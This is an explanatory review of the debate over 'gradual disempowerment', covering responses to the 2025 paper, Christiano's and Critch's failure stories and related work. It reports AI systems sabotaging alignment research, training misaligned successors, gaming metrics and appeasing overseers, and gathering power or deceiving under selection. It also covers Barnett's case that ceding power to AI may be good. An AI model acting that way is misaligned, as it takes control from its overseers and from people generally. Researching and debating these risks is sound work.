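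Davidson also found something new in the argument even where it ends in power concentration. Unlike in a coup, nobody has to plan to take power. The owners need only let competition and cultural change continue, and everyone else loses power. Guarding against conspirators would not prevent this, so it needs different remedies.

Davidson thought the most distinctive version involves AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their models. Competition favours systems that do the job well and divert some of the proceeds to worthless ends of their own. People get used to this and adopt beliefs that excuse it, for instance that AI systems deserve a share or that what happens in 20 years isn't their concern. In the extreme case, an owner has to use superintelligent AI to compete, and more than 99% of what it produces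 goes to things the owner doesn't value.

He doubted that such a halfway state would last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and the next ones would be better aligned and make more. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, which leads back to the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. After trying to make the strongest case he could, he found it more convincing than he had expected but still less worrying than those other dangers.

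In his notes, he also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they would themselves, so refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. Here he disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what people should want to keep.

### Leaving it to future AI

Kulveit says many alignment researchers told him that gradual disempowerment wasn't a priority, because either aligned AI would solve it later or humanity was doomed anyway. His essay describes this as one of several ways capable people avoided the argument. Some played what he calls a shell game, relying on the state to fix the economy, on culture to fix the state, and on the economy or the state to fix culture. Others nodded along, then turned to a more familiar question, such as whether machines would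 ever give massages as well as people.

Kulveit first jokes that the plan to wait for AI's answer would keep humans in control by having them do exactly what the AI tells them. He then admits that this is unfair and that better thinking may be able to solve the problem. His serious objection is that by the time anyone has a superintelligent adviser, weaker AI will already have spent years making people less necessary to the institutions that build and instruct AI. Those institutions would be asking how to keep people in control, and they would have less reason to want the answer.

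Mowshowitz partly defends the plan to ask AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He thinks AI companies' plan to have AI do their "alignment homework", working out how to make later systems safe, is much worse, because it requires a capable and well-aligned system before anyone is confident of having one. Asking about disempowerment comes later, when the alignment problem is supposedly solved, so the AI giving the advice is at least trustworthy. He still worries about irreversible steps.

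The two plans are harder to separate in practice, because the second relies on an AI adviser that the first produces. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes companies delegating a growing share of AI research and development to AI agents, while their leaders acknowledge that no company has solved alignment well enough. Misaligned agents doing this work could influence the training of more capable successors so that they were misaligned too. This is the bad case in Davidson's argument about alignment research, and the people who later asked for advice might have no way of telling whether it had happened.

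Davidson argues for waiting because people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops. An AI takeover or a coup may be too late to reverse by the time anyone notices it. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, so people would come to understand it far better than they can today, and they would have powerful AI to help. More extreme losses would also give everyone a stronger reason to stop them.

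Jedlička would probably agree that people will react, but he argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they respond to what they believe is coming, so they may not wait for the problem to arrive. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. Such a break could bring early limits on AI or serious conflict over it, and either way people would have no calm period in which to ask an AI for a plan.

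Waiting also assumes people will still be able to judge the plan when they get it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human skill and the rate at which people delegate to AI. In the model, skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others are delegating. If the AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, a society that starts with full skill and no delegation returns to that state after a small disturbance. Once the AI is more capable than a fully skilled person, even a little delegation tends to spread.

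The loss can then become irreversible, because in this model people learn by building on skill they already have. Once none is left, taking the AI away doesn't bring it back. That assumption is probably too strong, since people have revived lost crafts from books and an aligned AI could be an excellent teacher. But people would have to want to learn when the AI did the work better and nobody would pay them for learning it.

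A technical alignment researcher who commented on Kulveit's essay hadn't read the paper but had been thinking about similar arguments for months, and didn't know how to refute the claim that people might lose control even after solving alignment. The researcher had many ideas about technical alignment but none about this problem, and admitted feeling an impulse to dismiss it and get on with work they knew how to do. They still thought it made sense to continue their own work, because it was going well, but suggested that others in the field should consider trying to make progress on gradual disempowerment.

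## Would checks and balances or property protect people, and would the loss be bad?

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, his February 2025 response to the paper on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asked when people had ever been in control. He expected AI to have many human owners and the different systems to check one another, and he saw no argument that they would collude against humanity. His doubts about gradual disempowerment have little to do with whether AI systems obey their owners.

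### Cowen's objections

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies and states serve people mainly because they need people, so they can accept most of Cowen's point about control. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people's control over their governments is already very weak. If people never had much deliberate control, they have depended even more on being needed, and AI would remove their main protection. Cowen's question therefore makes "disempowerment" a slightly misleading word, but it doesn't refute the argument. Mowshowitz instead answered Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that human decisions have still shaped most outcomes, though some people's decisions counted for more, and that institutions break down when they fail people too badly.

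Cowen's point about ownership is stronger. He noted that people were already cloning DeepSeek's model for tiny sums, and asked why the future would not have "plenty of human ownership to boot". Mowshowitz replied that he had this decentralised world in mind. He adds the assumption that owners who let their AI systems act alone will beat those who don't, which would apply there too. He thinks the paper should have stated this assumption, although Kulveit and colleagues argue much the same about companies.

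Mowshowitz goes further and says that people will stop owning AI systems as well as supervising them. He expects many owners to set their systems free, and he refers economists to the history of slavery, presumably because some slaveholders let enslaved people earn money and buy their freedom. But Davidson pointed out that an owner can stop supervising a system and still collect its profits, so Cowen's expectation of widespread human ownership still stands unless something else separates people from their property.

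The paper's argument doesn't require AI systems to collude, so Cowen's objection fails. He is probably right that AI systems in China and America would not conspire together, but rival systems could each have no need for people. Mowshowitz thinks competition between them makes things worse, because then neither people nor any AI system would be in charge, and no system could decide to protect people. He thinks people would have to collude against the machines to keep any long-run influence.

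Cowen also offered an analogy that Mowshowitz dismissed too quickly. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against her, yet societies rarely do this to anyone except extreme criminals. This understates how often states have dispossessed minorities, and the individual is useful to her neighbours and much like them, which might not be true of people in an AI economy. But the analogy shows that someone can be hopelessly outmatched and still be safe, partly because of the law, including property law.

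### Living on capital

People who no longer earn wages could live on investments, as many retirees do. A dispute over whether this would work began a month before the paper appeared, when L Rudolf L (2024) challenged the common remark that money won't matter once AGI exists in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. A LessWrong commenter replied that people who say this usually mean only that saving money now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy.

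L Rudolf L argued that money currently has trouble buying talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX beat it. Anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI engineer, unlike a human one, so money would buy results directly. People without money would lose their main source of power, their labour, and whoever was rich when this happened might stay ahead permanently. L Rudolf L's best case was a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well and nobody can rise.

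Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this frozen hierarchy. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so fortunes grow but their relative sizes don't change. The strategy-stealing assumption gives much the same result. Alexander thought governments might well intervene. Voters tolerate great wealth partly because investment drives growth, and they might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats.

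A wealth tax would not have to be very high to work. If every fortune grew as fast as the economy and the government took 5% of the largest ones each year, their share of all wealth would halve in about 14 years, whatever the growth rate. This assumes that the owners can't hide or move their money and that the government still answers to voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt the second assumption. L Rudolf L also thought redistribution unlikely, because countries racing to use AI would need to attract the owners of capital.

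L Rudolf L and Alexander argued about which people would own the wealth. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubted that humans would keep owning most of it.

#### How the aristocracy lost its share

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in nearly every society and ran its politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been ideally placed to profit. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, often without any violence. Millidge thinks people would be in the same position if AI took over production, and he gives several reasons why the landowners lost their share.

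The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and supply chains, which landowners didn't understand well. AI could cause a similar shift by making computing power, or AI systems themselves, far more valuable than most of what people own today. Investors can try to protect themselves by buying a little of everything, but they can't buy shares in companies that don't yet exist or won't sell to them. Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example in August 2025. An ordinary person who was sure that AI would be the next big thing could not directly invest in Anthropic or xAI because both were private, even though nobody had set out to exclude her.

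Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital produces. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all of a tenant's surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same land would earn, so he charged the going rate and the industrialist kept the rest. An AI system that rented machines from people would probably know better than the owners how much it could earn from the machines. If it could keep what it earned above the rent, it could build up capital of its own.

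Millidge argues that even a small leak of this kind eventually dilutes the original owners, because the new owners' capital grows too. That is correct, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people begin with all the capital, the economy doubles ten times, and AI systems keep 1% of each gain on people's capital and all the gains on their own. People still own about 95% at the end. If the leak is 50%, they own less than 6%, although they are 58 times richer than when they started. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario, ten doublings take about 42 years.

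Millidge thinks, without giving data, that incumbents have historically captured less than half of the value created, which would put the outcome nearer the second case. He also accepts that people would probably live much better than they do now, so the disempowerment he predicts is relative. He expects their political power to outlast their economic power, and the transition to take decades or even centuries.

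His remaining reason is that owners have less control than they appear to. Shareholders in a large company know little about how it works, and its managers make nearly all the decisions. AI managers would work faster and know even more than their investors, so people might lose practical control well before they lost legal ownership.

A reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that if alignment works, people's AI systems would be loyal to them, which his analogy to the industrial revolution leaves out. In the reader's version, aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital would also have the complete devotion of the same percentage of industrialists and workers. The real industrialists kept their profits because they were independent people with purposes of their own. AI systems could keep profits only if the law let them own property, or if they could use people as fronts. Millidge's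 analogy holds only if AI is independent, so he recommends preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people.

Readers also argued over whether the aristocracy lost out. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. One reader estimated that if even 0.1% of the British still lived on rents from land as the old rentiers did, there would be about 68,000 of them, far more than Britain's current 1,500 or so nobles. Another asked for a chart showing what happened to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, but nobody produced one.

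#### Duvenaud's kings

Duvenaud took a darker view of the same history when he spoke to Wiblin. As he understood it, the English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, while Millidge thinks many of their descendants are better off than they would have been without industry. Neither gives figures, and both claims could be true, because a family can lose money and still gain antibiotics and cheap travel.

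Duvenaud also compared people to the English kings, who once had nearly absolute power. Decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the press, and the monarch became a figurehead. He feared that people would become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they didn't understand. English kings lost power partly through civil war and revolution, so the change was less peaceful than his account suggests. Their successors still live in palaces, which supports the view that losing power need not be bad.

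Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not collect a small rent forever. As in his conversation with Filan, he said the danger would come when land or some other basic resource became scarce. Governments could then take people's property lawfully. Some economists already defend property taxes by arguing that they push older people out of houses larger than they need, making room for families. A government might use the same reasoning against a family whose acre could support millions of AI minds.

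Wiblin thought people would have secured some of the Earth by then, since it is a negligible part of what AI could use in space. Duvenaud asked who could promise this on everyone's behalf. He worried, as with the nature reserve he had described to Filan, that an agreement might come only after people had lost the influence to shape it.

### Whether AI systems would respect human property

The strongest defence of property relies on self-interest. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi points out that all the wealth in Alaska not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would then wonder whose property was next, and would stop working and investing.

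Assadi therefore proposes giving AI systems property rights, so that they would also lose from a general collapse of trust. He expects this to protect people even if their labour is worthless and they live entirely on rents. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose legal rights for AI to avoid violent conflict. But Assadi says their argument assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect that demand to disappear, so Assadi's argument is more relevant to their scenario.

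Assadi describes cases in which his argument would fail. A single AI that could defeat everybody else would not need to reassure anyone. AI systems that coordinated far better than people could agree to respect one another's property and take everybody else's. They might also come to see the line between humans and AI as a natural place to stop respecting property. He considers a sudden leap in capability unlikely, giving rapid self-improvement of AI software a 5–10% chance, and thinks that AI systems that enter the economy gradually will become entangled in its laws.

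His historical evidence is mixed. He notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but this would be little comfort to people who lost most of what they had. He also grants that total expropriation may have been profitable when the Tasmanians were destroyed in the 19th century. Alaska is an imperfect test as well, because Alaskans vote and work, and have relatives in the other states.

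The larger problem is that Assadi addresses theft, while Millidge describes a loss that can happen without it. Letting AI systems legally own property, as Assadi proposes, would make violent seizure less likely, but it would also allow them to keep and reinvest the surplus that leaks from human owners, as Millidge's argument requires. A contributor to *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* described a similar danger, in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lose everything by due process.

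In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that people will become economically uncompetitive. He wants AI systems to have a stake in existing law so that governments can tax them to support people. He notes that high earners in America already transfer about a fifth of their income to the old, mostly to people they have never met, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw. A commenter objected that the comparison assumes people would keep control of the state, and that groups that lost all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

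Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, offer some evidence for Patel's side. Rich countries support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. Trammell and Ho explain this as an equilibrium in which each taxpayer pays because the others fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't. This arrangement could continue without anybody needing the recipients, but it could also collapse after a shock.

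Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control each would give people over capital. A basic income gives people money, but they control the machines only as voters. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares in companies. Universal basic capital gives shares to each citizen, who could vote them and collect dividends even if a company moved abroad. At the extreme, each citizen would own some equipment and a switch to shut it down. Flipping the switches together would be like a strike, the kind of leverage Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a badly designed switch on critical infrastructure would be extremely dangerous.

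*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on ordinary politics instead. It proposes a legal form called the A-corp and acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, which might leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. It argues that governments can use taxes to support people who lose their jobs. Taxes might even do less harm than they do now, because AI systems may not choose leisure over work. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper relies on people's power to vote and regulate AI. That works only if votes still influence the state once it no longer needs voters, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt this.

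### Would a peaceful loss be bad?

In a comment on the paper's announcement, Matthew Barnett accepted that people might lose relative power and argued that this could be good. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which he considered good because most other people gained a great deal and individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, since the economy was growing. He added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Parents want their children to become independent and pursue their own goals, and Barnett thought people could regard AI in the same way, provided the change was peaceful and lawful.

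Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do. Turner replied that AI systems would manage capital better, earn higher returns and end up owning all of it. If AI systems can own property and reinvest, Turner is right that people's share would shrink, but a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy may still provide a growing income. People would be in danger if the price of land or energy rose faster than that income.

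On law, Barnett argued much as Cowen did that legal institutions protect people even though each person is weak compared with the rest of society combined. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up legal institutions to keep people out of their habitats. But AI systems will start out inside human legal institutions, whereas chimpanzees had no laws for people to inherit. Assadi, following the researcher Katja Grace, adds that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, whereas people and AI can communicate. Turner's question is still serious in the long run, because a law binds the powerful only while enough of them want to keep it.

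Barnett and Millidge therefore draw opposite lessons from the same history, although they agree on most of what might happen. Both think people may live well while their share of power shrinks. Millidge wants to prevent this shift in power, at least until people can merge with AI and meet it as equals, while Barnett thinks it may be worth encouraging.

Barnett's lesson holds only if the newcomers matter morally. The workers who gained from industry could enjoy their gains, but it is not known whether AI systems experience anything. His lesson also depends on the law continuing to protect people who cannot defend that law themselves. The aristocrats were in an easier position because they could become industrialists, and they lost their privileges to people who shared most of their needs. Millidge's lesson holds only if AI systems become independent owners, like the industrialists, instead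 of staying loyal to human owners, and if losing control is bad even for people who live better than before.

A commenter under Millidge's essay made an argument very close to Barnett's. The commenter added that aristocrats had never been a single class with one interest, and that many gained personally from reform and came to value other people's freedom more than their own rank. Another reader asked whether this amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and argued that someone who adopts the winners' values will approve of any outcome. A third expected AI systems to care morally about themselves but doubted that they would care about people.

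Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin that the appearance of steady moral progress is an optical illusion. The past looks worse the further back people go because they judge it by its distance from their own values, so the trend doesn't show that future values will be better. By the same measure, any change after today would look like a decline to them, and any future society would be glad that it had won. He wanted people to preserve some broad version of their present values, without fixing every detail.

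Wiblin objected that this depends on there being no moral facts to discover. If there are, freezing today's ethics could be as foolish as freezing the science of the year 1000. Duvenaud replied that AI successors would still have to care about those facts, and that competition doesn't select for caring. It preserves useful things such as sight, memory and communication, but not children's laughter, family farms or particular languages. This is a good answer to the hope that things will turn out well on their own, but a weaker one to somebody who has designed AI systems with good values and wants to hand over control to them on purpose.

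Duvenaud expected that in a good future AI would run most things, as long as people would approve of how it was going if asked. Wiblin raised a harder case, in which AI systems can suffer and people exploit them indefinitely, so that keeping people in control would itself be an atrocity. Duvenaud thought that AI systems left to compete would probably mistreat other AI systems too. Even if so, that is an argument against uncontrolled competition, and it doesn't establish that people would treat AI any better.

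## Who had said this before, and how was it received?

Most of the ideas in "Gradual Disempowerment" had appeared elsewhere. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "whimpers", existential risks in which a civilisation survives but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything it values. He thought evolutionary competition could cause this, but he was describing a technologically mature civilisation, not people losing their work to AI.

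### Companies that trade without people

Scott Alexander described a business version of this scenario in his 2016 essay "Ascended Economy?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a company that replaces its workers with robots and its managers with software, until even its shareholders are investment funds run by algorithms. Its customers don't have to be people either. A mine can sell iron to a robot maker that sells robots back to the mine, and both can keep growing without producing anything a person wants.

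Alexander gave the danger a name, but researchers mostly mentioned it in passing. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger included it briefly in a 2018 classification of AI catastrophes, noting that market forces could create the economy Alexander described without any AI system planning it. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites his essay for the possibility that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

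Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy made a similar argument in 2015. They predicted that autonomous systems would increasingly dominate any field with high stakes, opponents and a need for fast decisions, such as corporate management or warfare, and that anyone whose rivals handed over control would have little choice but to do the same. In 2018 Sotala added that control over society could pass gradually to a group of AI systems that traded with one another. Andrew Critch left out both works when he listed earlier thinking on the subject in 2021, and a reader pointed them out. Another reader told him about "Autofac", a 1955 Philip K. Dick story he hadn't read, about automated factories that people can't stop.

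### Christiano's slow failure

The best-known predecessor is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Much like *Gradual Disempowerment* six years later, it opens with abrupt takeover as the usual picture of AI catastrophe. Christiano thought that picture was probably wrong and described two others, one slow and one sudden.

In the slow story, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, because reports can be counted. Training a system to make people safe is much harder, since it could also reduce reports by discouraging victims from making them. Companies can likewise raise profits on paper, and politicians can raise their approval ratings, without anyone being better off.

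In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice when a measure doesn't capture what they want, and they choose a better one. But each correction relies on human judgement about whether things are going well, while AI systems keep getting better at producing persuasive messages and good-looking figures. Eventually human reasoning can't compete, and people lose any real ability to steer society. Christiano didn't expect a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong, and he thought a country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

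The sudden failure in *What failure looks like*, "going out with a bang", comes from patterns of behaviour that seek to expand their own influence. Training may produce systems with these patterns by accident, because it rewards good performance and performing well helps a system gain influence. The systems behave usefully until a shock, such as a war, gives them a reason to stop. By then society depends on so many of them that it can't recover when they all fail together.

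Christiano's slow story has a lot in common with "Gradual Disempowerment", including the lack of a villain or a clear date. They differ mainly in the cause. In Christiano's story, machines pursue the wrong targets, so better alignment would help. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, which could happen even if every machine did what its owner wanted. They cite Christiano on the difficulty of overseeing AI labour.

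#### How readers took it

LessWrong's moderators featured the post, and a later copy of the page shows 437 points and 55 comments. Wei Dai wrote the highest-scoring comment, which had 105 points. He thought AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to capture most of the risk, and he listed several other ways, including AI propaganda that leaves people effectively insane.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, argued in a comment that scored 58 that Christiano's wording misled readers into picturing a disaster without armies. He said that if machines ended up with all the useful military power, people would lose their property by force, however gradual the lead-up. Duvenaud later predicted slow disempowerment followed by something like a coup, which is close to Shulman's view.

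Mowshowitz asked whether the slow story was a forecast, since he thought it described what was already happening. His comment scored 40. A reader of the 2025 paper made a similar complaint about bureaucracies and corporations. The question is fair for any slow scenario, because someone who says that a decline has already begun has to show what AI adds to it.

The discussion was long enough that Ben Pace, one of the site's moderators, later summarised it in a separate post. One reader of the summary insisted that the AI systems in the slow story are not narrow tools without goals. People evidently still disagreed about what Christiano had described, which is partly why they kept returning to it. In June 2021 the organisers of a survey of AI safety and governance researchers asked respondents to assess both of his stories, alongside takeover by a superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse.

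People had noticed the idea before 2025, and Christiano's post was one of the field's standard descriptions of AI catastrophe. But he was an alignment researcher writing about a failure of alignment, so readers who accepted his account of a slow catastrophe had more reason to expand the work they were already doing than to study wages, taxation or the dependence of states on their citizens.

### Critch and the production web

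Critch did want people to study something else. He is a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. His LessWrong profile lists races between companies and nations among his research interests. In 2020 he and Krueger wrote a long report called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. One of the risks it considered was that unemployment from automation could lead step by step to human extinction.

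Critch discussed the report on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast, in the episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The host said he came away especially interested in which safety problems industry would solve for its own reasons and which it would leave alone. Critch developed that question in a November 2020 LessWrong post that recommended areas of research. The post had 204 points by May 2024. It lacked concrete stories of how people might die out, so Critch wrote some.

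They appeared on 31 March 2021 in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors instead of one. His main story, the production web, goes roughly like this:

1. Several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
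2. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than firms that wait for people. Together they can operate without any outside supplier.
3. One of them develops software that also does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages.
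4. Goods become extremely cheap, so it is hard to argue in court that anyone has suffered harm. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and board members can't tell whether the firms serve people or only appease them.
5. People finally agree that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms no longer need to please people, and they use up farmland, water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

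Critch then changed the details to show that the result would stay the same. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, governments demand detailed reports, and the countries with the loosest rules attract the most business until the others relax theirs. He called a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if people at the front and back change places or someone stops to look in a window.

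If competition drives the process, fixing or shutting down one company's AI won't stop it, because another company will take over the role. Critch wanted researchers to work on the rules and bargains between actors as well as on single systems. He recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn while interacting, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a decision.

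Step 5 of Critch's story already contains the idea that people are safe only while the firms need them, but he didn't build on it. Kulveit and colleagues made that dependence the centre of their argument and extended it from companies to culture and the state.

### The objection from Kosoy and Christiano

In his 2025 comment on the paper, Greenblatt recalled that Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano had objected to an earlier post on similar grounds. He almost certainly meant Critch's 2021 post, because both made the objection in its comments.

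Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theory, thought the production web was a story of ordinary misalignment, because the management software in it doesn't serve the goals of the companies that own it. She accepted that several aligned systems might trap one another in an outcome bad for all their owners, but she didn't think the stories showed this happening. Critch asked her to point to a decision where a single system was badly misaligned with its owner.

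Christiano made the same objection from the shareholders' side. He argued that competition explains why a company whose AI worked for its shareholders would automate, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as possible, but not why those shareholders would end up with nothing. Such a company would also work as hard to secure food and oxygen for its owners as it did to secure electricity for its factories. He also asked why the automated chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board where things were heading.

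Critch replied that the board would already have told the software to stop consulting it. In his account, the software at first meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch had thought the bargaining failure was obvious, but admitted he should have named it at more points in the stories.

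Christiano was not persuaded. He regarded a system as a textbook case of misalignment if it kept its owner happy from day to day while drifting further from what the owner wanted, or if it behaved well only when somebody could check.

#### How much alignment is enough

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "alignment." Christiano and Kosoy spoke of systems as aligned or misaligned, while Critch thought of alignment as a quantity that could be high without being perfect. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of a million delegated decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owner wanted, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain.

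The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that losses compound. An owner who can notice and correct the drift starts again from a high number. One commenter suggested that the real dispute was over how much work such corrections would take. If a few people could make one in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition caused the drift. If each one took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano was right to call the system misaligned.

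#### What it costs to care about people

They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by spending some of its resources on people. Christiano thought it loses very little. In his example, the average person saves 99% of their income and someone else saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the lower saver's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third, which supports his side more strongly than he claimed.

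The result depends heavily on the gap in savings rates, however. Somebody who saves 50% while the rest save 99% would lose about 99% of their share over the same period. People's needs take a large part of income now, though they would take a small part in an economy thousands of times larger. Critch granted that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when ruthless actors might pull ahead before any agreement restrained them.

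Christiano, reasoning much as he had about strategy-stealing, asked why those actors would pull ahead of people who care about human flourishing but invest just as hard. Critch answered with an example of two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about efficiency makes its host more productive, and the rival culture copies the subculture to keep up. Each step looks sensible to the culture that takes it, but the two subcultures can cooperate more easily than their hosts can because they want the same simple thing.

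Christiano tested this on a made-up industry in which American and Chinese widget makers cooperated better than their governments. He argued that an American company that gave its methods away to Chinese companies would make less money than one that sold them, so competition would weed it out. He asked for a concrete form of cooperation that would survive competition, and Critch didn't find one that satisfied him.

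Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders that they and everyone they knew were going to die. Leaders would treat that more like nuclear war, which they have avoided, than like climate change, where the harm falls mostly on others. He concluded that aligning each AI reasonably well with its owner would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a single takeover of the world.

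Critch had the stronger argument about the board, because an owner may choose to stop checking even if the software is loyal. But he never fully explained why shareholders who stopped following the details would also lose their money. Davidson made the same criticism of the 2025 paper. The thread also barely covered people with no shares. When Critch mentioned that many workers feel used by their employers, Christiano replied that the economy served some people better than others, but that this had little to do with companies failing their shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues started from those workers, so this objection is weaker against their argument than it was against Critch's.

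#### Where new researchers should go

Much of the argument was about what newcomers to the field should work on. Critch thought that companies worth trillions of dollars would work on alignment anyway, because they want their products to do as they are told, so a thoughtful newcomer could do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story those companies try to control their systems and fail. He was also sceptical of most of the research that Critch recommended. Kosoy added that if people had an AI that reliably served its owner, they could ask it to design the cooperative systems.

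Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, summarised the production web alongside a new failure story that Christiano had published a week after it. He thought neither story would be very plausible without failures of both alignment and coordination. He guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers at the time, but that which subject a person found interesting mattered more. Critch agreed enthusiastically with this last point. He and Christiano left their main disagreement for readers to judge.

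### What readers did with Critch's post

By May 2024 Critch's post had 271 points and 64 comments. LessWrong's moderators featured it, and it went through the site's review of the best posts of 2021. One reviewer called it among the most important posts on AI risk and said he made everybody he mentored study it, although he doubted that real companies would adopt every efficient change as promptly as Critch assumed. Another reader disagreed with the review because they thought the biggest dangers came from AI systems with goals and that the post distracted from them.

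Outside the forum, Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group set aside a Friday session for the post. More than 50 later posts link to it, among them a reading list for the MATS training programme and two essays by Kulveit and Rose Hadshar from the spring of 2023. So Kulveit, the lead author on "Gradual Disempowerment", knew about the production web long before he wrote the paper. Many of the other links come from surveys of the field, newsletters and lists of disagreements. These show that people treated Critch's scenario as a standard one, but they are little evidence of whether those people worked on it.

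Some readers did follow up a side remark, in which Critch agreed with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI safety should learn from organisations that rarely have accidents. The moderator who featured the post asked to hear more about this, and in August 2022 a LessWrong post on high-reliability organisations and AI companies linked back to Critch's post. Critch was pessimistic about his main proposal. He wrote in the comments that he expected researchers worried about extinction to neglect problems with many AI systems and many owners for at least another three to five years.

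### Papers in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Critch included the production web in an academic paper he wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They classified large-scale risks by whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they intend the harm. The production web is one of their examples of diffused responsibility, where many people contribute and nobody is to blame. Kulveit and colleagues cite the paper in their first sentence, as part of a growing body of research on existential risk from AI.

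Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" in the same year. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance of traits and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet these conditions because developers make many versions, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. He expected companies and armies under pressure to keep the versions that win, which may be those that deceive people or gather power. His remedies include giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

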